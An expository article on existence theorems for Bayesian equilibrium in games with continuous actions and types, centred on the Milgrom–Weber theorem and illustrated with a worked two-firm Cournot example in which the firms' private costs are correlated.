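# When Bayesian Equilibria Exist in Games with Continuous Actions

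## Bayesian games with continuous actions, and why equilibrium is in doubt

A Bayesian game is a model of strategic choice in which each player knows something the others do not and chooses an action based on it. In a sealed-bid auction for a painting, for example, a bidder knows what the painting is worth to her but can only guess what it is worth to her rivals. The economist John Harsanyi introduced the model in 1967, along with a solution concept now called Bayesian equilibrium (or Bayes–Nash equilibrium). In such an equilibrium, each player has a plan that covers everything that player might turn out to know, and no player can gain by changing only their own plan.

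Whether such an equilibrium exists matters mostly to people who want to use one. For example, economists can't study how equilibrium bids respond to a reserve price if there are no equilibrium bids. Einy and Haimanko (2019), in *Equilibrium Existence in Games With a Concave Bayesian Potential*, attribute the wide use of Bayesian games in work on auctions and oligopoly to the existence of equilibria in quite general classes of these games. Contract theorists rely on the same existence theorems when several employers or sellers offer terms to people with private information.

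Actual bids come in whole cents, but treating them as continuous can simplify the analysis. He, Sun and colleagues (2021) argue in *Characterization of equilibrium existence and purification in general Bayesian games* that a finite grid of bids can require awkward combinatorial arguments with several rounds of approximation, while a continuum lets the analyst use calculus. With a continuum, however, an equilibrium is no longer guaranteed to exist.

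### The parts of the game

The players are $i = 1, \dots, n$. Player $i$'s type $t_i$, an element of a set $T_i$, is everything the player privately knows when choosing an action $a_i$ from a set $A_i$. Chance draws the type profile $t = (t_1, \dots, t_n)$ from a joint distribution $p$, the common prior, and each player forms beliefs about the others' types by conditioning $p$ on their own type. The payoff $u_i(a, t)$ may depend on everyone's actions and types. Some models add a state that affects payoffs and that no player observes, such as the amount of oil under a tract of land. *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (Kojevnikov and Song, 2025) includes one. The information structure is the joint distribution of the types and, if there is one, the state.

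A pure strategy assigns one action to each type. A behavioural strategy $\sigma_i$ assigns to each type a probability distribution over actions, $\sigma_i(\cdot \mid t_i)$, and must be measurable in the type, a technical requirement that makes averages over types well defined. If all players use behavioural strategies, player $i$'s expected payoff before anyone learns a type is

$$U_i(\sigma) = \int_T \int_A u_i(a,t)\, \sigma_1(da_1 \mid t_1) \cdots \sigma_n(da_n \mid t_n)\, p(dt).$$

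In words: draw the types from the prior, let each player randomise independently given her own type, and average the payoff. Once player $i$ has learned $t_i$, the same average runs only over the others' types, with the prior conditioned on $t_i$:

$$U_i(\sigma \mid t_i) = \int_{T_{-i}} \int_A u_i(a,t)\, \sigma_1(da_1 \mid t_1) \cdots \sigma_n(da_n \mid t_n)\, p(dt_{-i} \mid t_i).$$

The subscript $-i$ stands for all players except $i$.

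These two formulas give two versions of the equilibrium condition. The condition before types are drawn is $U_i(\sigma^*) \ge U_i(\sigma_i, \sigma^*_{-i})$ for every player $i$ and every alternative strategy $\sigma_i$. The type-by-type condition is $U_i(\sigma^* \mid t_i) \ge U_i(\sigma_i, \sigma^*_{-i} \mid t_i)$. Jacobovic and Solan (2024), in *Bayesian games with nested information*, call a profile that meets the first condition a Harsanyi equilibrium and reserve "Bayesian equilibrium" for a profile that meets the second.

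Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 1* that the same profiles meet both conditions if every type has positive probability. With a continuum of types, a single type usually has probability zero, so a player can choose a suboptimal action for one type without lowering her overall expected payoff. This matters little under a common prior. If a set of types with positive probability could gain by deviating, the player could raise her overall payoff by switching the actions of just those types, so her original strategy was not optimal. Optimality before types are drawn therefore amounts to optimality for almost every type (all types outside a set of probability zero).

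In an approximate equilibrium, a player's strategy can be very nearly optimal overall even though some types choose badly. If types with total probability 1/100 could each gain 1 by deviating, the player's overall gain would be only 1/100. Kojevnikov and Song require optimality for every type, because players without a common prior have no agreed distribution for deciding which types to neglect.

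### The finite case and the fixed-point recipe

Harsanyi proved that a Bayesian equilibrium exists whenever the sets of types and actions are finite. A small example shows why. If a player has three types and two actions, a behavioural strategy is three numbers between 0 and 1, the probabilities with which the three types take the first action. The set of all such strategies is a solid cube, which is convex (it contains the segment between any two of its points) and compact (for a set in finite-dimensional space, closed and bounded). Expected payoff is a polynomial in these numbers and the opponents' corresponding numbers, so it is continuous. If the opponents' strategies are fixed, it is also linear in the player's own numbers, up to a constant.

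The standard existence proof uses only those properties. It has the same structure in John Nash's 1950 theorem on finite games and in the generalisation that Wolitzky credits to Debreu, Fan and Glicksberg in 1952. For each profile $\sigma$, let $B(\sigma)$ be the set of profiles in which every player plays a best reply to what the others do in $\sigma$. An equilibrium is a fixed point of $B$, meaning a profile $\sigma$ that belongs to $B(\sigma)$.

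Compactness and continuity guarantee that best replies exist, since a continuous function on a compact set has a maximum. By Berge's maximum theorem, they also guarantee that a limit of best replies is a best reply to the limit, because each inequality of the form "this strategy does at least as well as that one" still holds in the limit when both sides converge. Linearity makes the set of best replies convex, because a mixture of two optimal strategies is also optimal. Kakutani's theorem then gives a fixed point for any such set-valued map on a convex compact set in finite dimensions, and Glicksberg and Fan extended it to infinite-dimensional spaces.

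Without these properties, even very simple games can lack an equilibrium. A player who wants the largest number in $[0,1)$ has no best choice, because the set excludes 1. A player on $[0,1]$ whose payoff is $a$ for $a < 1$ and 0 at $a = 1$ also has no best choice, because the payoff is discontinuous at 1. In matching pennies, one player wants two coins to show the same face and the other wants them to differ, so one of them would always gain by switching. The set {heads, tails} is not convex, but letting the players randomise replaces it with a convex set of probabilities, and an equilibrium then exists.

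The usual argument for the existence of an equilibrium still works with a continuum of actions, but it runs into difficulty when players also have types. Without private information, a strategy is a probability distribution on the action set, and the natural notion of closeness is weak convergence. *Equilibria in infinite games of incomplete information* (Carbonell-Nicolau, 2021) defines distributions as converging weakly when the average of every bounded continuous function converges. If the action set is compact and payoffs are continuous, then under weak convergence the set of distributions is compact and expected payoff is continuous.

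### What a continuum of types changes

With a continuum of types, a strategy is a function on a continuum, which is a point in an infinite-dimensional space. In such a space, one has to choose what it means for two strategies to be close. A topology specifies that choice by listing the sets that count as open. A sequence converges to a point if it eventually stays in every open set around that point, so more sequences converge when there are fewer open sets.

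Compactness means, roughly, that every sequence has a convergent subsequence, so it is easier to get in a topology with few open sets, where more sequences converge. But continuity is then harder to get, because payoffs must converge whenever strategies do. A topology with many open sets reverses both effects. Einy and Haimanko describe this conflict for pure strategies. In the "strong" topology, where the distance between two strategies is the average distance between the actions they prescribe, expected payoffs are continuous under mild conditions, but the strategy sets tend not to be compact. In the corresponding weak topology, the strategy sets are compact but continuity fails.

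The difficulty can be seen with a single player. Suppose her type is uniform on $[0,1]$ and her action is a number in $[-1,1]$. For each $n$, the strategy $s_n$ divides the type interval into $2^n$ equal pieces and prescribes $+1$ and $-1$ alternately, starting with $+1$ on the first piece. As $n$ grows, the prescribed action alternates over ever shorter intervals of types.

Any two of these strategies differ by 2 on exactly half of the interval and agree on the rest, so their average distance is always 1. If a subsequence converged at almost every type, the average distance between its terms would shrink to zero by the dominated convergence theorem, since all values lie between $-1$ and $1$. So no subsequence converges pointwise almost everywhere, and the set of pure strategies is not compact in the strong topology.

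A weaker notion of closeness compares strategies only by their averages against fixed weights $g(t)$. With $g(t) = t$, the average $\int_0^1 t\, s_n(t)\, dt$ is $-1/4$, then $-1/8$, then $-1/16$, and it tends to zero. The average tends to zero for every other integrable weight too, so in this weak sense the sequence $s_n$ now has a limit, the strategy that always prescribes 0. But if the payoff is $a^2$, every $s_n$ earns exactly 1 while the limit earns 0, so the payoff is not continuous under this notion of closeness.

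The way out is to let the limit be random. Say that behavioural strategies $\sigma_i^k$ converge weakly to $\sigma_i$ if

$$\int_{T_i} \int_{A_i} f(t_i,a_i)\, \sigma_i^k(da_i \mid t_i)\, p_i(dt_i) \;\longrightarrow\; \int_{T_i} \int_{A_i} f(t_i,a_i)\, \sigma_i(da_i \mid t_i)\, p_i(dt_i)$$

for every bounded function $f$ that is measurable in the type and continuous in the action. Here $p_i$ is the marginal of the prior, the distribution of player $i$'s type alone. For the oscillating strategies,

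$$\int_0^1 f(t, s_n(t))\, dt \;\longrightarrow\; \int_0^1 \tfrac12\big[f(t,1) + f(t,-1)\big]\, dt.$$

Over a very short stretch of types, a well-behaved $f$ hardly changes with $t$, while $s_n$ equals $1$ on half of the stretch and $-1$ on the other half. If $f$ is badly behaved, we first approximate it by step functions. The right-hand side is the average for a player who tosses a fair coin between $1$ and $-1$ whatever her type. So the limit is a coin toss, although no type tosses a coin under any $s_n$. The coin toss also earns 1 under the payoff $a^2$, so this payoff no longer causes difficulty.

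### Behavioural and distributional strategies

A second way to write a strategy makes this convergence easier to picture. A distributional strategy for player $i$ is a joint distribution $\mu_i$ over her types and actions whose marginal on types is the given $p_i$. Milgrom and Weber (1985) built their existence theorem on this notion in *Distributional Strategies for Games with Incomplete Information*, with an emphasis on the empirical predictions of game-theoretic models.

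Turning a behavioural strategy into a distributional one takes a single integral: for a set of types $S$ and a set of actions $C$,

$$\mu_i(S \times C) = \int_S \sigma_i(C \mid t_i)\, p_i(dt_i).$$

Conditioning $\mu_i$ on the type recovers a behavioural strategy. This strategy is unique except on a set of types with probability zero, so each distributional strategy represents a class of behavioural strategies that differ only on such sets. In the oscillating example, the distributional form of $s_n$ puts its probability on alternating segments of two horizontal lines over the type interval, at heights $1$ and $-1$. As $n$ grows, the segments get shorter, and in the limit each line carries half the probability, spread evenly, which is the distributional form of the coin toss.

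Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean (2017), in *On the Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Bayesian Games*, note that under a common prior an equilibrium in behavioural strategies exists if and only if one exists in distributional strategies, so choosing between them is largely a matter of convenience. Balder (1988), in *Generalized Equilibrium Results for Games with Incomplete Information*, went back to behavioural strategies and got a stronger theorem by developing weak convergence for them directly. With compact action sets, the set of behavioural strategies is convex and compact by Balder's results, and each player's expected payoff is linear in that player's own strategy by construction.

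The remaining requirement is that expected payoffs be continuous in all the strategies at once. Continuity in one player's strategy at a time is easy to show. With the other players' strategies fixed, averaging over their types and actions gives a function of player $i$'s type and action that is continuous in the action whenever $u_i$ is, so weak convergence applies. This argument fails when two players' strategies converge together, because two rapidly oscillating strategies can stay correlated if the players' types are closely enough related, whereas the coin tosses they converge to are independent. Milgrom and Weber ruled this out with one condition on payoffs and another on the information structure.

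### Continuity of payoffs and of information

The condition on payoffs is one of several related conditions that are easy to confuse. A function is continuous if, at each point, small enough moves of the input change the output by as little as one likes. How small the moves must be can depend on the point. For example, $1/a$ is continuous on $(0,1]$, but near zero even tiny moves can change the output a lot. A function is uniformly continuous if, for any allowed change in the output, one bound on the size of the move works at every point. For example, $a^2$ is uniformly continuous on $[0,1]$, because a move of less than $\varepsilon/2$ always changes the output by less than $\varepsilon$. Every continuous function on a compact set is uniformly continuous.

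A family of functions is equicontinuous if, for any tolerance, one bound on the change in input keeps the change in output within that tolerance for every function in the family. In a Bayesian game, the family consists of the payoffs as functions of actions, one for each type profile. The payoffs $t a$ with $t$ and $a$ in $[0,1]$ are equicontinuous. The payoffs $\sin(a/t)$ with $t$ in $(0,1]$ are not, because although each is smooth in $a$, the wave gets arbitrarily steep as $t$ approaches zero.

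Accounts differ slightly on what the 1985 theorem assumed. Einy and Haimanko say it assumed equicontinuous payoffs, a condition Balder later weakened to continuity in actions. Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean say it assumed payoffs jointly continuous in types and actions on compact sets, which is stronger because it implies equicontinuity.

Existence can also be proved by using equicontinuity of the strategies rather than the payoffs. By the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem, every sequence in a bounded and equicontinuous family of functions on a compact set has a uniformly convergent subsequence, so a set of strategies can be compact even in a topology with many open sets. *Continuous Behavioural Function Equilibria and Approximation Schemes in Bayesian Games* (2017) and *Generalized Bayesian Nash Equilibrium with Continuous Type and Action Spaces* (2024) both use this approach, together with Schauder's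 fixed-point theorem, a relative of Kakutani's for single-valued maps. They obtain equilibria that are continuous functions of the type. This requires a game in which best replies do not change sharply with the type and strategies like $s_n$ are never best replies.

The condition on information uses "continuity" in another sense, for probability distributions. A distribution $\nu$ is absolutely continuous with respect to a distribution $\lambda$ if every set with probability zero under $\lambda$ also has probability zero under $\nu$. Equivalently, $\nu$ has a density with respect to $\lambda$, a function $q$ such that $\nu(D) = \int_D q\, d\lambda$ for every event $D$. For example, the uniform distribution on $[0, 1/2]$ has a density with respect to the uniform distribution on $[0,1]$, equal to 2 on $[0, 1/2]$ and 0 elsewhere. A distribution that puts all its weight on the point $1/2$ has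 no such density.

A Bayesian game has absolutely continuous information if the prior has a density with respect to the product of its marginals, which is the distribution that would result if chance drew each player's type independently. Independent types satisfy this condition with density 1. Any prior on finitely or countably many types also satisfies it, because if a combination of types has positive probability, then so does each type in it, and the product therefore gives the combination positive probability too. Types can also be correlated. For example, two types on $[0,1]$ with joint density $q(t_1, t_2) = 1 + (2t_1 - 1)(2t_2 - 1)$ tend to be high together and low together, but each is uniform on its own, so $q$ is also the density with respect to the product. The condition fails if both players observe the same uniformly distributed number, because the diagonal $t_1 = t_2$ then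 has probability one under the prior and probability zero under independent draws.

A density $q$ is useful because it moves the correlation from the prior into the payoffs. He and colleagues observe that a player with payoff $u_i(a,t)$ under the prior $p$ is in the same strategic position as one with payoff $u_i(a,t)\,q(t)$ who faces independent types. In the example, a pair of types near $(1,1)$ gets almost double weight and a pair near $(0,1)$ gets almost none.

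## Two firms with private costs: the Milgrom–Weber theorem at work

Two firms make the same product, and each knows its own cost of production but not its rival's. Firm $i$ chooses a quantity $q_i$ between 0 and 2, and the product then sells at the price $4 - q_1 - q_2$. Each unit costs firm $i$ an amount $c_i$ between 0 and 1, so its profit is

$$u_i(q,c) = q_i\,(4 - q_1 - q_2 - c_i).$$

This is a Cournot game, the standard model of firms that compete by choosing quantities, with private information about costs added. The costs have the joint density

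$$f(c_1,c_2) = 1 + k\,(2c_1-1)(2c_2-1), \qquad -1 \le k \le 1.$$

Each cost is uniform on $[0,1]$ for every $k$, and the correlation coefficient between the two costs is $k/3$. The costs are independent when $k=0$, and $k=1$ gives the density used above as an example of correlated types. When $k$ is negative, a firm with a low cost is more likely to face a rival with a high cost.

The game is simple enough to solve by hand, so showing that it has an equilibrium doesn't require a deep theorem. It is a good example for following the Milgrom–Weber proof because every object in the proof has a formula here.

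### The theorem and its two conditions

Milgrom and Weber allow any finite number of players. Each type set $T_i$ is a complete separable metric space, a class that includes intervals, the whole real line and many spaces of functions. Each action set $A_i$ is a compact metric space, and payoffs are bounded and measurable. Write $\hat p = p_1 \times \cdots \times p_n$ for the product of the marginals of the prior $p$. The theorem has two conditions:

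- **Equicontinuous payoffs.** For every player $i$ and every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a set $E$ of type profiles with $p(E) \ge 1-\varepsilon$ such that the functions $a \mapsto u_i(a,t)$, one for each $t$ in $E$, form an equicontinuous family.
- **Absolutely continuous information.** The prior $p$ has a density $f$ with respect to $\hat p$.

If both conditions hold, the game has an equilibrium in distributional strategies. Under a common prior, this is also an equilibrium in behavioural strategies, and almost every type plays optimally.

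Milgrom and Weber give simpler conditions that imply each of these. The payoff condition holds if the action sets are finite, because a small enough move within a finite set leaves the action unchanged. It also holds if payoffs are uniformly continuous in actions and types together, since the same bound on moves then applies when only the actions change. The Cournot profits satisfy this second condition because they are polynomials on a compact set. Direct calculation shows that, whatever the costs, the slope of $u_1$ in $q_1$ lies between $-3$ and $4$, and its slope in $q_2$ lies between $-2$ and $0$. The set $E$ can therefore contain every pair of costs.

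The information condition holds if types are independent, if there are only countably many, or if they have a joint density. Kojevnikov and Song show that if the prior $p$ has a density with respect to some product distribution $\nu = \nu_1 \times \cdots \times \nu_n$, then it also has one with respect to the product of its marginals, $\hat p$. Each marginal $p_i$ then has a density $h_i$ with respect to $\nu_i$. The prior puts no probability where some $h_i$ is zero, and where all the $h_i$ are positive, $\hat p$ and $\nu$ give probability zero to the same sets. So a set with probability zero under $\hat p$ has probability zero under $p$.

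This makes the condition easy to check for most priors that economists write down. For example, two jointly normal types with correlation $r$ have an ordinary joint density whenever $-1 < r < 1$, so they satisfy the condition even at $r = 0.999$. Their density with respect to the product of the marginals is unbounded when $r \neq 0$, but the theorem does not require it to be bounded.

*Constrained School Choice with Incomplete Information* (2021) also applies the 1985 theorem to dependent types, in a model of school admissions. Students submit rankings of schools, and their types are drawn without replacement from a distribution $\mu$. This amounts to drawing types independently and keeping the result only if they all differ. Conditioning on an event of positive probability always produces a density relative to the independent draws, equal to one over the event's probability on the event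 and zero elsewhere. With two students and ten equally likely types, for example, the types differ with probability $9/10$, so the density is $10/9$ on pairs of different types and zero on the rest. The payoff condition also holds because there are finitely many rankings, so the existence of an equilibrium follows directly from the theorem.

### A compact convex set of strategies

A distributional strategy for firm 1 is a probability distribution $\mu_1$ on the rectangle $[0,1]\times[0,2]$ of costs and quantities, with a uniform marginal on costs. Any mixture of two such distributions also has a uniform marginal on costs, so the set of strategies is convex. For instance, an equal mixture of "always produce 1" and "always produce 2" is the strategy of a firm that tosses a fair coin between the two quantities at every cost.

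Compactness comes from Prokhorov's theorem, by which every sequence in a tight set of probability distributions has a weakly convergent subsequence. A set of distributions is tight if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, a single compact set has probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ under all of them. In the Cournot game, the distributions are tight because the whole rectangle is compact.

Even if types can be arbitrarily large, probability cannot escape to infinity along a sequence of strategies, because the choice of strategy does not change the marginal distribution $p_i$ of types. Any distribution on a complete separable metric space is tight, so for every $\varepsilon > 0$ some compact set of types $K_i$ has probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ under $p_i$. The compact set $K_i \times A_i$ then has probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ under every strategy. A limit of strategies also has marginal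 $p_i$, so it is itself a strategy.

### Moving the correlation into the payoffs

The next step is to show that expected payoffs are continuous when all players' strategies vary together. With the density $f$, player $i$'s expected payoff becomes

$$U_i(\mu) = \int u_i(a,t)\, f(t)\; \mu_1(dt_1,da_1)\cdots\mu_n(dt_n,da_n).$$

This is the reformulation with independent types described earlier, and He and colleagues call the product $w_i(a,t) = u_i(a,t)f(t)$ the density-weighted payoff. Greinecker, Meier and Podczeck (2026) point out in *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* that Hans Witsenhausen used a parallel assumption in 1988 to reduce a dynamic control problem, in which information arrives over time, to a static one.

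In the original Cournot game, firm 1's profit does not depend on $c_2$ once the quantities are fixed, but its density-weighted profit in the reformulated game does. Results that require each player's payoff to depend only on that player's own type therefore may not apply to the reformulated game.

The integral now runs over a product of the players' strategies, which helps in proving existence. If $\mu_1^m$ converges weakly to $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2^m$ to $\mu_2$, then the product $\mu_1^m \times \mu_2^m$ converges weakly to $\mu_1 \times \mu_2$. The proof starts with functions of the form $g_1(t_1,a_1)\,g_2(t_2,a_2)$, with both factors continuous. Under independent types, the average of such a function is the average of $g_1$ times the average of $g_2$, and each of these converges. On a compact set, sums of such products approximate any continuous function uniformly, by the Stone–Weierstrass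 theorem, and tightness ensures that little probability lies outside the compact set.

The Cournot profit is already a finite sum of such products. Multiplying out $w_1$ and averaging gives

$$U_1(\mu_1,\mu_2) = \mathbb{E}[q_1(4-q_1-c_1)] - \mathbb{E}[q_1]\,\mathbb{E}[q_2] - k\,\mathbb{E}[(2c_1-1)q_1]\;\mathbb{E}[(2c_2-1)q_2],$$

where each expectation involves only one firm's strategy. A fourth term drops out because $2c_2-1$ averages to zero. Every expectation in the formula is the average of a continuous function, so it converges when the strategies converge weakly, and $U_1$ is continuous.

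The last term contains the whole effect of the correlation. The number $\mathbb{E}[(2c_1-1)q_1]$ is negative if firm 1 tends to produce less when its cost is high. If firm 2 behaves the same way, its corresponding number is also negative, so the product of the two is positive. A positive $k$ then lowers profits because the firms tend to produce large quantities at the same time.

To test this, let both firms produce $1+s_n(c_i)$, where the oscillating strategy $s_n$ alternates between $1$ and $-1$ over ever shorter intervals of types as $n$ grows. Each firm's output then alternates between 2 and 0 as its cost rises, with an average of 1 and $\mathbb{E}[(2c_i-1)q_i] = -2^{-n}$. The average of $q_1q_2$ is therefore $1 + k/4^n$. This tends to 1, the same average as when each firm tosses its own fair coin to choose between 2 and 0, so the payoffs converge to those from the limiting strategies.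 If both firms observed the same cost, their outputs would always match, and the average of $q_1q_2$ would be 2 for every $n$.

*Locally Finite Knowledge Structures* (2011) states in general terms that, with a weak topology on strategies, absolute continuity makes the map from a compact strategy space to payoffs continuous.

### Payoffs that do not split into simple terms

In most games $w_i$ is not a polynomial. The payoff or the density may even jump as types change, and weak convergence of distributional strategies directly controls only the averages of continuous functions. The proof therefore replaces $w_i$ with a bounded continuous function $g$ that is close to it on average:

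$$\int_T \max_{a}\,\big|u_i(a,t)f(t) - g(a,t)\big|\; \hat p(dt) \;\le\; \varepsilon.$$

The type profile in the reformulated game has the distribution $\hat p$ whatever strategies the players use, so replacing $w_i$ with $g$ changes player $i$'s expected payoff by at most $\varepsilon$ for every strategy profile. The expected value of $g$ is continuous in strategies. Letting $\varepsilon$ go to zero therefore shows that $U_i$ is a uniform limit of continuous functions, and hence continuous.

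Equicontinuity lets us find $g$. Let $E$ be a set of probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ on which the payoffs are equicontinuous. Since the set of action profiles is compact, we can choose finitely many profiles $a^1,\dots,a^m$ so that every profile $a$ is as close as we need to at least one of them. Then, for every $t$ in $E$, each $u_i(a,t)$ is within $\varepsilon$ of a weighted average of the values $u_i(a^j,t)$ at nearby profiles $a^j$. We can choose weights that vary continuously with $a$ and do not depend on $t$.

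That leaves only the $m$ functions $u_i(a^j,t)f(t)$, which depend on types alone. Each is integrable, and bounded continuous functions can approximate any integrable function as closely as desired on average. Replacing the originals with these approximations gives $g$. Outside $E$ the interpolation may be poor, but if payoffs never exceed $B$ in absolute value, the resulting error is at most $2B\varepsilon$. A small enough tolerance brings the total error below any chosen level.

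In the Cournot game $w_1$ is continuous, so $g$ can be $w_1$ itself. Under a different prior, $g$ may have to differ from $w_1$. Suppose the density is $3/2$ when both costs lie on the same side of $1/2$, and $1/2$ when they lie on opposite sides. Each cost is still uniform, but the density jumps when either cost crosses $1/2$. The density equals $1+\tfrac12 s(c_1)s(c_2)$, where $s$ is $1$ below $1/2$ and $-1$ above. Replacing $s$ with a continuous ramp that falls from $1$ to $-1$ over an interval of width $\delta$ around $1/2$ gives a continuous approximation to the density.

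The new density differs from the old one by at most $1/2$, and only when at least one cost falls in the interval. Under independent uniform costs, this has probability below $2\delta$. Profits never exceed 4 in absolute value, so expected profit changes by less than $4\delta$. This bound holds for all strategies, because the firms' strategies do not affect how likely their costs are to fall near $1/2$.

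### The fixed point, and the equilibrium itself

The strategy sets are now convex and compact, and each $U_i$ is continuous in all strategies and linear in player $i$'s own strategy. Glicksberg's fixed-point theorem therefore gives an equilibrium.

For the two firms, this establishes that a pair $(\mu_1^*,\mu_2^*)$ exists but gives no hint of what it looks like. To find it, consider firm 1 with cost $c$. Its expected profit is a strictly concave quadratic in $q_1$, so it has a single best quantity and does not randomise in any equilibrium (except possibly at costs with total probability zero). Setting the derivative to zero gives

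$$q_1(c) = \tfrac12\big(4 - c - \mathbb{E}[q_2 \mid c_1 = c]\big).$$

Suppose that firm 2 produces $a - b\,c_2$ for some constants $a$ and $b$. Firm 1 then needs only the expected cost of its rival, which is

$$\mathbb{E}[c_2 \mid c_1=c] = \int_0^1 c_2\,\big[1+k(2c-1)(2c_2-1)\big]\,dc_2 = \frac12 + \frac{k(2c-1)}{6}.$$

Substituting this into the formula for $q_1(c)$ shows that firm 1's best reply is also linear in its cost. For it to have the same two constants, the coefficients of $c$ must match, which requires $2b = 1 - bk/3$, and so must the constant terms, which requires $3a = 4 + b(3-k)/6$. Hence

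$$q(c) = a - bc, \qquad b = \frac{3}{6+k}, \qquad a = \frac13\left(4 + \frac{b(3-k)}{6}\right).$$

The solution is $q(c) = 17/12 - c/2$ when costs are independent and $q(c) = 29/21 - 3c/7$ when $k=1$. All quantities lie strictly between 0 and 2 for every admissible $k$, so the output limits never bind, and the solution is optimal for every cost, not just almost every cost.

| $k$ | Slope $b$ | Output at cost 0 | Output at cost 1 | Expected profit |
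|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-1$ | 0.600 | 1.467 | 0.867 | 1.391 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 1.417 | 0.917 | 1.382 |
| 1 | 0.429 | 1.381 | 0.952 | 1.376 |

Correlation changes how strongly output responds to cost, but average output is $7/6$ for every $k$. When $k=1$, a firm with cost 0 expects its rival's cost to be $1/3$, rather than the $1/2$ it would expect if costs were independent. It therefore expects the rival to produce more, so it produces a little less itself. A firm with cost 1 expects its rival's cost to be $2/3$ and produces a little more than it would under independence. Expected profit falls slightly as $k$ rises because the firms' outputs are more often large at the same time.

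The equilibrium is unique, apart from changes at costs with total probability zero. Let $D$ be the largest difference between two equilibria in either firm's output at any cost. A firm's expectation of its rival's output differs by at most $D$ between the two equilibria, so its best reply differs by at most $D/2$. Hence $D \le D/2$, which means $D = 0$.

This argument does not use the density $f$, and Einy and Haimanko prove that Cournot games with linear demand have an equilibrium under any information structure. Their method relies on the special form of the profits, so the Milgrom–Weber theorem is more useful when profits lack that form. Suppose $4-q_1-q_2$ is replaced with any continuous function of total output, perhaps one with flat stretches and steep drops. A firm may then have two or more best quantities at the same cost, guessing a linear strategy no longer helps, and an equilibrium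 may require randomising. The existence proof still works because profits are still continuous in quantities and the prior is the same. It would fail if a firm had to pay a fixed start-up cost for any positive output, since profit would then jump at zero.

### Continuity in actions is enough

Users of the theorem often cite it for uniformly continuous payoffs. In a footnote on agents who communicate with several principals, *Robust Equilibria in General Competing Mechanism Games* (2021) gives uniform continuity together with absolutely continuous information as an example of conditions under which an equilibrium exists. These conditions are sufficient, but uniform continuity in actions and types together restricts how payoffs change with types, which the theorem doesn't require. Treating it as necessary would rule out many games that the theorem covers.

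Suppose the government pays a subsidy of $1/4$ per unit to any firm whose cost exceeds $1/2$. Firm 1's profit then jumps by $q_1/4$ as its cost crosses $1/2$, so the profit is not continuous in the firm's type. But at each pair of costs, the profit is still a smooth function of the quantities, with a slope in $q_1$ between $-3$ and $4$. The profits are equicontinuous in actions, so the theorem applies.

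Payoffs of this kind also arise when a model includes a state that nobody observes. If the price is $4+s-q_1-q_2$, where $s$ is an unknown shock to demand, the firms cannot make their quantities depend on $s$. The analyst can therefore replace $s$ with its conditional expectation given the two costs, $m(c_1,c_2)$, and check the information condition for the costs alone. The function $m$ may not be continuous, but it is constant for each pair of costs, so the profit $q_1(4+m(c_1,c_2)-q_1-q_2-c_1)$ is continuous in quantities.

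The payoff condition also covers some families that are not equicontinuous, because it allows an exceptional set of types with small probability. The payoffs $\sin(a/t)$ from the earlier example are one such family. If $t$ is uniform on $(0,1]$, the types below $\varepsilon$ have probability $\varepsilon$. For the remaining types the slope never exceeds $1/\varepsilon$, so their payoffs are equicontinuous and the condition holds.

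The same thing happens in every game with compact action sets, provided only that $u_i(a,t)$ is measurable in types for each action profile and continuous in actions for each type profile. Let $C(A)$ be the space of continuous functions on the set $A$ of action profiles, where the distance between two functions is the largest gap between their values at the same action profile. Each type profile $t$ determines a point $u_i(\cdot,t)$ of this space, so a random draw of $t$ from the prior gives a random point of $C(A)$.

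Because $A$ is compact, $C(A)$ is a complete separable metric space. Every probability distribution on such a space is tight, so for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a compact set $K$ of functions that contains $u_i(\cdot,t)$ with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. By the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem, every compact set in $C(A)$ is equicontinuous. The set $E$ of type profiles whose payoff function lies in $K$ therefore satisfies the payoff condition.

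A more concrete argument gives the same conclusion. For each $t$, let $\omega(t,\delta)$ be the largest change in payoff from moving the action profile by at most $\delta$. A continuous function on a compact set is uniformly continuous, so $\omega(t,\delta)$ tends to zero with $\delta$ for each $t$, though the convergence may be much slower for some $t$ than for others. Egorov's theorem implies that the convergence is uniform in $t$ outside a set of arbitrarily small probability, which means that the payoffs are equicontinuous in actions outside that set.

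The converse also holds, up to a set of probability zero. If the payoff condition holds, then for each $m$ payoffs are continuous in actions on a set of type profiles with probability at least $1-1/m$, so they are continuous for almost every type profile. With compact actions, "equicontinuous outside a set of small probability" and "continuous in actions for almost every type profile" therefore describe the same games. So Kojevnikov and Song can describe the 1985 result as a theorem about payoffs continuous in actions, even though Einy and Haimanko credit Balder with reducing equicontinuity to continuity. The later condition is much easier to check, but it covers no payoffs that the original condition, with its exceptional set, excludes.

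### Balder's version

Neither condition involves distances between types. Distances appear only in the set-up and in the proof, which uses them to show that the strategies form a compact set and to approximate measurable functions of types by continuous ones. In many models, no particular measure of distance between types is the natural choice. For example, recording the firms' costs under scrambled code numbers would completely change the distances between recorded types without changing the game.

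*Generalized Equilibrium Results for Games with Incomplete Information* removes the topology on types by working with behavioural strategies. Balder (2002), in *A Unifying Pair of Cournot–Nash Equilibrium Existence Results*, gives a later statement and proof of the extended theorem. Type sets are arbitrary measurable spaces, and action sets are compact and metrizable. The prior has a density with respect to the product of its marginals. Each payoff is jointly measurable in types and actions, and continuous in actions for every type profile. Payoffs may be unbounded, provided that

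$$\max_{a}|u_i(a,t)| \le \varphi_i(t) \quad\text{for some } \varphi_i \text{ with } \int \varphi_i\,dp < \infty.$$

There is then an equilibrium in behavioural strategies. This later version even allows countably many players.

The integrable bound matters when types have no upper limit. Suppose the firms' costs are independent and exponentially distributed with mean 1. Firms with very high costs will choose to produce nothing, but a firm with cost $c$ that did produce 2 units could lose almost $2c$, so no constant bounds the profits. However, firm $i$'s profit never exceeds $4+2c_i$ in absolute value, and this bound has expectation 6, so the theorem applies.

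The proof uses the earlier notion of weak convergence for behavioural strategies, which is defined by averages of functions that are measurable in the type and continuous in the action. The density-weighted payoff $w_i = u_i f$ is such a function, and its bound $\varphi_i f$ has the same integral under independent types as $\varphi_i$ has under the prior. The proof therefore doesn't need to approximate $w_i$ by a function continuous in types, which was the longest step of the earlier proof.

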